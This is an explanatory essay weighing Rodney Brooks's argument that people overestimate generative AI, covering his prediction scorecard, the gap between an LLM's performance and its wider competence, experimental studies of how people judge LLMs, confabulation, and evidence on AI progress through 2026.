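# Rodney Brooks's case that people overestimate generative AI

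## What Brooks claimed and how he scores his predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a prominent critic of the excitement around generative AI. Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content after training on large collections of examples. Most of his argument concerns large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Brooks accepts that these systems are impressive, but he argues that people see one do something well, assume it can do many other things, and expect it to transform office work and robotics within a few years.

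Brooks received a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984, according to his MIT CSAIL staff page, *Rodney Brooks*. He directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1997 to 2003, then was founding director of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also co-founded three robot companies. iRobot made robot vacuum cleaners and has since gone bankrupt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories between 2012 and 2018. His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots that look like shopping carts. This gives him a commercial interest in the dispute over humanoids, since investors are also backing human-shaped machines for warehouses. He has experience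 with both kinds of robot, and says he has built and delivered more humanoids than anyone else.

### The interview and the "not on the verge" list

The best-known statement of Brooks's case is a TechCrunch interview published on 29 June 2024, *MIT robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks thinks people are vastly overestimating generative AI*. "Vastly overestimating" is the headline's wording. Brooks himself was milder, saying that he was not calling LLMs unimportant, but that "we have to be careful [with] how we evaluate them".

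Brooks's central claim in the interview is that people who see an AI system perform a task judge its wider competence as they would a person's, and usually overestimate it. He also said that people have come to expect exponential growth everywhere because of Moore's law, the long run of regular doublings in computer chips. He gave the iPod's storage capacity as an example of doubling that stopped.

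When someone suggested that Brooks build an LLM to tell his warehouse robots where to go, he thought it would slow them down. If 10,000 orders arrive and must ship within two hours, the work is data processing, optimisation and planning, and the robots can take their instructions from the warehouse's management software. He was also sceptical that LLMs would let robots do things they could not do before, arguing that the hard part of physical action is control theory and related mathematics. He did see a use for spoken instructions in the care of elderly people at home.

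He also warned that unless engineers carefully limit how they deploy an AI system, which he calls "boxing in", rare cases keep turning up that take decades to find and fix. His own warehouses are boxed in, with constant lighting, clear floors, and robots that a worker can grab by the handlebar and push out of trouble.

Programmers do not come up in the interview. That claim comes from the yearly review of predictions that Brooks (2025) published on 1 January 2025, in a passage listing what "we are not on the verge of". The list covers:

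- replacing and eliminating people in white-collar or blue-collar jobs, though their tasks may shift;
- a revolution in medicine and the role of doctors;
- the elimination of coding as a job;
- humanoid robots taking over jobs that involve physical interaction with the world;
- the replacement of car and truck drivers worldwide;
- the replacement of scientists by AI programs.

Brooks mostly leaves open how soon "on the verge" means. He did say that humanoids would not take jobs for decades. For LLMs, the closest he comes to a date is in the same review, where he scorns forecasts of mass job losses "in the next couple of years". His wording could mean that coding will still exist as an occupation in 2027 or that it will look much the same in 2040, and the first claim is much easier to defend. He also doesn't grade the items on the list. His reputation for holding himself to account rests on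 a separate set of predictions, most of which concern machinery.

### How the scorecard works

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published three tables of dated predictions, on self-driving cars, on robotics and AI, and on human spaceflight. He wanted wrong predictions to have consequences, which he thought most pundits escaped, and he promised to review his own every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He based each date on how far the technology had already come. If versions of it were in use at scale and only incremental work remained, he thought it might arrive fairly soon. If only prototypes existed, he expected it to take a long time, and if nobody had shown it even in a laboratory, much longer. He then allowed extra time for adoption and gave each date in one of three forms.

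| Label | Meaning | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| NET (no earlier than) a year | It will not happen before that year | It happens sooner |
| BY a year | It will happen by that year | The year ends without it |
| NIML (not in my lifetime) | It will not happen before 2050 | It happens before 2050 |

Some entries combine NET and BY to give a window. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) marked accurate predictions green, those that proved too pessimistic red and those that proved too optimistic blue. He has said that he leaves the original predictions and dates unchanged, but the first driverless taxi service in a major US city was NET 2022 in 2018 and is NET 2021 in the 2025 and 2026 tables. The slip does not help him, because he holds that no such service had appeared by either date.

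In January 2025 Brooks added another grade, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived much earlier than he expected but differ from what their promoters had promised. The main example is Waymo, the robot-taxi company owned by Google's parent. Brooks had predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032. By the end of 2024 Waymo was running a service in San Francisco that, Brooks conceded, "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He declined to call his prediction too pessimistic, arguing that remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and that the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

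This argument has some merit. Brooks had ruled out remote operation in his comments as early as January 2019, well before the service existed, and the cost of remote staff affects whether such taxis can make money. But Waymo's staff give advice and do not steer, and by then a passenger in San Francisco could do most of what the entry described. The new grade also softens the verdict only when Brooks has been too pessimistic, which is the kind of error his critics would most like to catch.

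### LLMs as the "next big thing"

Two entries in the AI table bear on language models. In the first, Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge, NET 2023 and BY 2027. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, the method that took over computer vision after 2012.) He added that somebody was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. In January 2024 he declared the prediction fulfilled by LLMs. The date fits, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and dominated discussion of AI through 2023. The remark about papers also fits, since *Attention Is All You Need* appeared in June 2017 and introduced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs.

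The phrase "beyond deep learning" is a problem because an LLM is a deep neural network. Brooks himself described generative AI as relying on deep learning in his May 2025 post *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, and he presented LLMs as the latest stage of some sixty years of work on neural networks in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026).

Brooks has to defend the prediction as one about a change of fashion, and his past statements support that reading. When a commenter named Yann objected in 2018 that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he had never meant it would. He expected the hype around it to burst and a new "poster child" to take its place, and he proposed testing this by which phrase turned up most often in applications to graduate school. In January 2022, in a passage that the blog New Savanna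 (2022) reproduced, he again described the prediction as being about AI's "go to hot topic". On that reading, LLMs easily qualify as the new topic he predicted.

If Brooks's prediction is read as one about a technical successor to deep learning, generative AI does not fulfil it, and his later forecasts suggest that nothing else will in time. In March 2025 he predicted that research would produce several candidates to succeed the simple artificial neurons on which deep learning rests, but no clear winner by 2036. This implies that he did not think a successor had arrived in 2023. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (8 November 2026), Brooks granted that neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) were having "success after success", but argued that they might still stop making progress at some unknown date.

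The entry also doesn't show that he foresaw what LLMs would do. In January 2021 Brooks classed GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, among the "overhyped stupidities" of the previous year. Until 2023 he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asked himself whether he saw LLMs coming, answered "No and yes", and said he had been lucky with the date. The prediction deserves credit for forecasting the timing of enthusiasm in the field, but very little for forecasting the technology.

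### The conversational agent

The second entry was about a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In January 2024 he judged that half of this had happened. People could now talk aloud to ChatGPT, and it did not fall into obvious patterns, but it had no lasting memory beyond its token buffer, the recent text that the model can read while producing its next word. Two years later Brooks wrote, "I was too optimistic." He thought an LLM would need a separate mechanism, such as a memory of past episodes, and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

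Companies were already selling products with a separate memory mechanism. OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 extended it to draw on a user's past conversations. Anthropic and Google added comparable features to Claude and Gemini before the end of 2025. These features save notes about the user or search old chats, then add what they find to the text the model reads before it answers. The model itself does not change, so this falls short of the continuous updating Brooks had in mind, and the system can use only what the notes or search supply. But the features did carry context from one month to the next in the year he named, in a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

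Brooks mentions none of these features in his comment of January 2026. He also applies a stricter standard than the original entry did, asking for a coherent agent that talks as though it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". His verdict of "too optimistic" is reasonable by that standard, but he seems to have marked himself down for a prediction that, as worded in 2018, came roughly true. The original entry was also badly specified, because the 2025 date has neither a NET nor a BY attached and a reader cannot tell whether he meant it as the earliest date or a deadline.

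### Why "no earlier than" favours the cautious

Few predictions in the tables lack a label. NET is by far the most common label, and it suits a forecaster who expects delay. A prediction of NET 2028 is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so it is right even if the event never happens.

Of the fourteen entries in the 2018 table on robotics and AI, five include a BY date. Four of those concern opinion: academics complaining about the limits of deep learning, the technical press and then the popular press taking up the theme, and general agreement on the next big thing. Only the fifth concerns what machines can do. It gives 2040 for the general availability of dexterous robot hands, and Brooks wrote "(I hope!)" beside it.

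In his 2021 scorecard, Brooks proposed a paler blue for NET ("no earlier than") predictions that had gone green but still had not come true years later, which would have marked them as too hopeful in spirit. His Mars predictions show why such a colour might be useful. He predicted people on Mars NET 2032 and a permanent colony there NET 2036. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) admits that both dates now seem "wildly optimistic" to him, yet he expects to tick off both as "not wrong".

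A NET ("no earlier than") date is informative when other people are promising something sooner, as they were in 2018. Brooks keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true. His dates were a better guide than theirs. The scorecard therefore supports his view that new machines reach everyday use later than their makers say. It is weak evidence about LLMs, which no entry mentions by name, and weaker still about software that hundreds of millions of people can start using without buying new equipment.

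In the housekeeping post of 26 July 2026, Brooks retired the three long tables and settled seven predictions up to eighteen months early. Six were NET dates, including two for robots that would physically help elderly people or carry parcels to the door. He called all six correct because nothing close to the predicted events had happened. The seventh was a BY date of 2026 for regular suborbital tourist flights more than once a week, and he conceded that he had been too optimistic. He also became stricter with himself about his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large US cities before 2028, agreeing to count services that use remote helpers. Nineteen predictions remain open, five of them NIML, and none falls due before 2030. He will mention each when its date arrives and keep reviewing the three fields every January.

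Brooks's yearly reviews will now give more weight to five predictions that he first posted on 26 March 2025 and that run to 1 January 2036. They cover artificial neurons, quantum computers, self-driving cars, LLMs and humanoid robots. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) expects that the ability to explain which data led to which outputs will be key to deploying LLMs well, and that companies will compete over the mechanisms that constrain them. He expects the dexterity of humanoid robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and walking humanoids to stay too dangerous for people to stand near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system. The humanoid prediction is easier to test because, although "pathetic" is imprecise, a robot in ordinary use with hands nearly as good as a person's would refute it. The LLM prediction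 sets no threshold, so Brooks will have to decide for himself whether explanation turned out to be "key".

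## Judging a machine's competence from one good performance

Brooks's central argument is as much about the people who watch AI systems as about the systems, and it rests on a distinction between performance and competence. Performance is what people see a system do on a particular task, and competence is the wider range of related things it can reliably do. People infer competence from performance all the time, and they are usually right when they judge each other. In Newsweek's interview *The Myth Buster*, Brooks gave the example of someone who gives directions from one place to another in English. A listener can safely assume that this person could also give other directions and talk about other things in English.

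One good performance is evidence of a person's wider competence because related abilities nearly always come together in people, but they need not in machines. A satellite navigation device gives better directions than most strangers but cannot discuss anything else. Brooks argues that people still judge machines as they judge each other, so they assume a machine can do everything that a person who performed as well could do. LLMs are misjudged this way because their language is fluent. People who write fluently about a subject can usually reason about it and tell true statements from false ones, so readers assume that an LLM can too.

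The first law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (Brooks, 2024) is that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in areas that seem related, and that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". Brooks's idea predates ChatGPT. It is one of the errors in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), and it goes back at least to *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015).

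If a machine's abilities are combined differently from a person's, people who judge it by human standards will make mistakes, but some of those mistakes could be underestimates. Brooks therefore needs separate evidence for the word "overinflated", and he relies mainly on history. After IBM's Watson program beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company announced plans for a physician's assistant based on it, possibly within 18 months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outdo them within five years. Brooks points out that doctors and radiologists are still very much in demand. These were serious overestimates by well-informed people, but Brooks picked them to illustrate hype, so they can't show how often people underestimate machines.

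### The invented library calls and the appeal of magic

Brooks's first use of ChatGPT, which he described in January 2026, is a good example of performance without the expected competence. He was adapting a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, for Apple's new M1 chips. Apple's security measures had blocked his old way of running freshly compiled code. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions, including which Apple library calls (ready-made functions in the operating system) to use and with what arguments. The names looked just like those of Apple functions he knew. When he tried to build the program, his tools reported that the functions did not exist. He asked ChatGPT for their documentation, and it produced an apology.

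A human programmer who could list such functions in such detail would almost certainly have used or read about them. ChatGPT had learned how Apple names functions but had no reliable record of which ones exist. Brooks calls such plausible but false output "confabulation" rather than the usual "hallucination".

The second of the 2017 "sins" that Brooks applies to LLMs is "indistinguishable from magic", after Arthur C. Clarke's remark about advanced technology. People who don't understand how something works cannot tell where it will stop working. Brooks's example is Isaac Newton, who spent half his working life on alchemy because he had no way of knowing that chemistry cannot alter the nucleus of an atom. Brooks argues that people who cannot explain an LLM's answers similarly see no reason it couldn't also diagnose diseases, teach children and write software as well as a professional.

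This point also counts against confident sceptics, because someone without a working model of a system cannot be sure that its limits are close. Brooks concedes that nobody really understands why LLMs do as well as they do, which ought to make him less certain about what they will never do.

### What experiments show

Research on how people generalise about AI supports Brooks's account of how they misjudge it more than his claim that they overestimate it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked online participants how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each participant how an LLM had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections.

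For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This fits the wording of Brooks's law, which covers only areas that "seem related", better than it fits his looser remarks about people who think LLMs are magic. The team also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, in line with a pattern in the survey data. Participants apparently learned more from failures than from successes, which we would not expect of people overly impressed by one good performance.

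Vafa and colleagues then used BERT as a stand-in for human beliefs and measured how well those beliefs matched the actual performance of eight LLMs. If *b* is the believed probability that the LLM will be right, the score is *b* when it is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. A larger *α* penalises mistakes more heavily, and a user should rely on the LLM only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). For users willing to rely on an LLM at 50% confidence, GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight, with a normalised score of 0.569. For users who needed 99%, it came last with 0.379, behind the far weaker Alpaca at 0.392. The most capable model therefore produced the most misplaced confidence when mistakes were heavily penalised, as Brooks would probably expect. However, the gap is small, and the result depends on simulated beliefs about models that are now about three years old.

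Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge machines by their sense of what is difficult for humans. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on the harder problems. This effect was about half as strong as it was among 222 participants who predicted another person's results. Participants also lowered their estimate of the AI's ability more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

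In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", only 15% did. This is good evidence for Brooks's view that people trust a machine with too many tasks when it resembles a person.

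The same habit can also make people trust a machine too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some participants saw errors that a person might have made, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless but much stranger errors, as if the chatbot had answered the car seat question with advice about baby food. Of those who saw the strange errors, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so people turned away from a good system because its failures looked inhuman.

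In a later study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the errors increased. But errors on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on complex ones, even though they did lower people's stated expectations of AI. People may hold mistaken beliefs about what is easy for a machine without acting on them much.

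Two other experiments are closer to Brooks's position. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants tried to predict GPT-4o's choices, but their predictions were closer to people's average choices than to GPT-4o's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. That expectation is almost exactly what Brooks's first law describes. Taken with the parenting study, it suggests that people overrate a machine after seeing it do something impressive and underrate it after seeing it do something silly.

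### Forecasts that were too low

People, including skilled forecasters, have also underestimated AI's progress. A 2022 tournament asked 169 participants to forecast future events, including whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across that and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%.

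Enthusiasts made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed predictions from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Brooks accuses people like these of getting carried away. The group's median forecast was close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills.

These forecasts don't refute the first law, which concerns what a system can do now, not how fast its successors will improve. They also concern scores on single tests, which measure performance rather than general competence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medal revealed little new ability, since the five problems the AI systems solved were no harder than ones they could already solve. Still, Brooks presents overestimation as the normal human error about AI,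 and on this evidence experts who judged the technology cautiously were less accurate than its admirers.

### Whether predicting the next word rules out reasoning

Brooks also says that LLMs only pick likely next words and therefore cannot reason or know what is true. He called them "sophisticated autocomplete" in the Newsweek interview. This claim is separate from the first law, because people could be poor judges of LLMs even if LLMs reasoned well.

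An LLM does produce its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word:

1. Software splits the text so far into tokens and turns each into a long list of numbers.
2. The network passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions, and further calculations transform the result.
3. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
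4. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

In the first stage of training, developers feed the network real text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers it uses in these calculations, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. Formally, they reduce the average of −log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*), where *xₜ* is the token at position *t*.

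In January 2025, Brooks described the user's question as entering on one side of the model and staying fixed there. He was working from the diagram of the original 2017 transformer, a translation system in which an encoder processed the input and a decoder used the result to produce the output. GPT-type models have only the decoder and treat the question and answer as one continuous text. This mistake has little effect on his argument, because both designs produce one token at a time.

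His inference from the design is more doubtful. Brooks suggested that an LLM essentially looks up the question in its weights and merges answers to similar questions from its training data. But the training objective rewards accurate predictions however the network arrives at them. A network can continue a famous quotation from memory, but to continue "7,481 × 369 =" correctly when that calculation isn't in its training data, it needs some way of multiplying.

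Training can produce methods that nobody programmed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a "clock face" of 113 hours. It was trained on fewer than a third of the possible sums but could do the rest. The researchers examined its weights and found that it converted the numbers into rotations and combined them. The network does only predict the next token, but that doesn't explain how it gets the answer.

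Developers have since added a good deal to next-token prediction. Brooks wrote in July 2024 that LLMs "cannot reason at all". Two months later OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering. During this kind of training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and developers adjust its weights to favour the working that led to correct answers. Each line of working becomes input for the next, so a hard problem can receive far more computation than an easy one. After such training, a token's probability depends partly on whether it tends to lead to a right answer, and not only on how often people write it.

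Tools can also help by exposing a model's mistakes. A model that can run code would have received the same error message as Brooks about the missing Apple functions, and could have tried something else. Mathematicians have an even stricter tool in proof checkers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Because the checker rejects bad proofs, a model's failed attempts do no harm as long as one attempt passes.

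If LLMs mainly looked up and merged existing answers, they should do badly where no answer exists. Exam results are only a partial test of this. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) contains very difficult questions from many disciplines, and the best model at the time scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The gain is large, but the questions have known answers and tools can find information.

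Open problems in mathematics are a better test, because nobody has written down the solution. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, describes a dispute over credit for the method. In December an Anthropic model found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Proof checkers accepted a formal version, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

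Brooks can still say that what LLMs do is not what humans do when they reason, and he may be right. But he also had a practical objection to the word. He wrote that calling LLM output "reasoning but different" leads to gross failures in predicting how well the technology will work. His own position has done badly by that standard, because anyone who relied in 2024 on the statement that LLMs cannot reason at all would have had no grounds to expect their mathematical results in 2026.

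### Where LLMs are still unreliable

The part of Brooks's claim that holds up is that good output in one place doesn't reliably predict good output in another. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a pattern many users will recognise, in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Small changes in wording can determine whether the answer is right. A high average score is therefore of limited use to someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is correct.

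Asking a model whether it can do a task isn't a reliable way to find out. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that LLMs overestimated their ability to complete tasks, and continued to do so while working through multi-step tasks. More capable Claude models judged their own abilities more accurately, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Ability also transfers unevenly between neighbouring fields. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and GPT-4o received the same evidence about 100 possible advances in AI research and answered yes-or-no questions. People were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%, barely better than chance. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

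Confabulation persists for reasons that developers partly understand. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so training models to score well encourages guessing. OpenAI's accompanying figures compare two of its small models on short factual questions without web search. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. Developers can evidently greatly reduce confabulation without giving a model more knowledge, but a model that is wrong about as often as it is right still needs checking.

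The mathematics results make Brooks's warning more relevant in one way. A lawyer who reads that an AI system has settled a famous problem may well assume that it can be trusted to cite real cases, even though the proof was checked and the citations may not be.

### Boxing in

Brooks's remedy is to box systems in, as he does in his warehouses, and in the case of LLMs to check their output as well. In his account of the three laws, chess programs could succeed through computing power because chess is a closed world with no surprises. Roads are an open world, where tornadoes and drifting sheets of styrofoam turn up without warning. A person often supplies the missing judgement, as when someone using a search engine ignores the bad results. Brooks told Newsweek that he expected LLMs to handle language and pass requests to other modules that operate within guardrails.

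By January 2026 Brooks thought that LLMs were being boxed in. His examples were the links to sources in Google's Gemini, a company advertising on San Francisco buses with the slogan "Get your AI to behave", and the rapid improvement of coding assistants. He wrote that boxing LLMs in makes them better, which more training does not necessarily do.

The first half of that contrast is hard to accept after two years of such large gains from reasoning training. The second half has held up well. Compilers and proof checkers are boxes in Brooks's sense, and they have let people use unreliable models for work that demands complete accuracy. They have also widened what the models can do, which one would not expect from Brooks's talk of cages and limits. But few fields have anything like a proof checker. No program can certify that a medical opinion or a business plan is sound, so a person has to check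 it, which may take as long as the original task.

This lends some support to his 2025 prediction of "arms races" over such controls. A company that found a cheap and dependable way to check legal or medical output would have a large advantage, but so far AI companies have competed at least as hard on the abilities of their models. The other part of the prediction, about tracing outputs to data, is further from being achieved than Brooks's example implies. Gemini's links lead to web pages relevant to an answer, but they do not show which training data produced it.

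## Continued progress, adoption and programmers' jobs

Brooks has two answers to people who say next year's AI systems will fill the gaps in today's. He doubts that progress will continue at its recent rate, and he argues that even technology that works takes decades to change how people earn a living.

### The iPod and repeated doubling

Brooks uses "exponentialism" for the mistake of assuming without good reason that a technology will keep improving by repeated doubling. In the interview with TechCrunch, his target was the idea that if GPT-4 is this good, then GPT-5, 6 and 7 must be far better. His counterexample was the iPod, whose storage grew from 10 GB to 160 GB in four doublings. The 160 GB model came out in 2007. Ten more doublings, one a year until 2017, would have multiplied its capacity by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

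160 GB × 1,024 = 163,840 GB, or about 160 TB

The iPods on sale in 2017 held no more than 256 GB. Brooks's doubling rate is a little too fast, because the first four doublings took about five and a half years, but the slower rate still gives an absurd 25 TB.

Brooks said the iPod's storage stopped growing because nobody needed more. Apple advertised the 160 GB model as holding 40,000 songs, and few people own that many. Hard drives kept improving for other uses, and by 2017 data centres could buy 12 TB drives.

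The example is therefore weak evidence about AI, where demand is still rising quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks gave a better test: anyone who forecasts repeated doubling should be able to point to room for improvement similar to what early computer chips had. He explained that Moore's law lasted so long because the chips of the 1960s used currents many orders of magnitude larger than they needed to tell a 1 from a 0. Engineers could therefore halve those currents again and again before reaching physical limits.

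Brooks applies this test to robot motors, which have little room to improve, but not to LLMs. One of his remarks suggests that LLMs have plenty. He mocks AI companies for seeking nuclear power to teach their models what a person learns with a 20-watt brain. If a brain can learn on 20 watts, current training methods are far from a physical limit, although nobody knows whether today's kind of neural network can close the gap.

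### The expected slowdown

In January 2024 Brooks warned that another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse after disappointed hopes, might come soon. "Get your thick coats now," he wrote (quoted in Hiltzik, 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*). Nearly three years later, no such collapse has happened.

A year after that warning, Brooks questioned AI companies' assumption that performance would keep improving with even larger networks and more data. The companies had found that large networks did much better than small ones, but Brooks, citing a Wall Street Journal report of disappointing results, thought it was "probably not the case" that the improvement would continue.

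Brooks was right, at least about OpenAI, that pretraining, the first stage of training, was bringing little improvement. Pretraining reduces the average of −log *p* on the training text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Developers measure its success by the same average on text the model has not seen, which they call the loss, or log-perplexity. Lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on code from its own codebase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Brooks's claim remained true for about another year.

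The models got much better anyway, because developers had turned to reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss cannot measure such gains, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Brooks had treated one source of improvement as if it were the only one. Moore's law also continued after particular methods were exhausted, because chipmakers kept finding new ones.

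Pretraining then recovered. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity had been falling by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing.)

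It isn't clear how long this can last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and got two years of ordinary research gains at once. If so, the rate should fall again when the backlog runs out. Two broader capability indices also show no matching break in trend. METR researchers have suggested that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use a longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

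METR's other evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the previous pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these findings.

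In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist gives a more modest reading. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. METR may therefore have observed a single speed-up that reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. That would be a good reason not to expect the pace of progress to double every year. It would not help Brooks's case much, because on this account both companies kept up their faster pace.

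AI agents have also improved at paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and counted how often people judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores on the index of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

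That is roughly a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, or four doublings, the same number as the iPod's. The index covers work that clients had paid for, and such a fast rise is very hard to reconcile with Brooks's view that the technology's improvement was running out. Even the best model still fails on most of the projects, though, and Brooks would be right to object to extending the curve, because two more doublings would take the score to 165%.

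### What Brooks now says about extrapolation

Brooks is more cautious in his post of 8 November 2026 than in his judgement of January 2025. He builds the post around the saying that things work until they don't, and don't work until they do.

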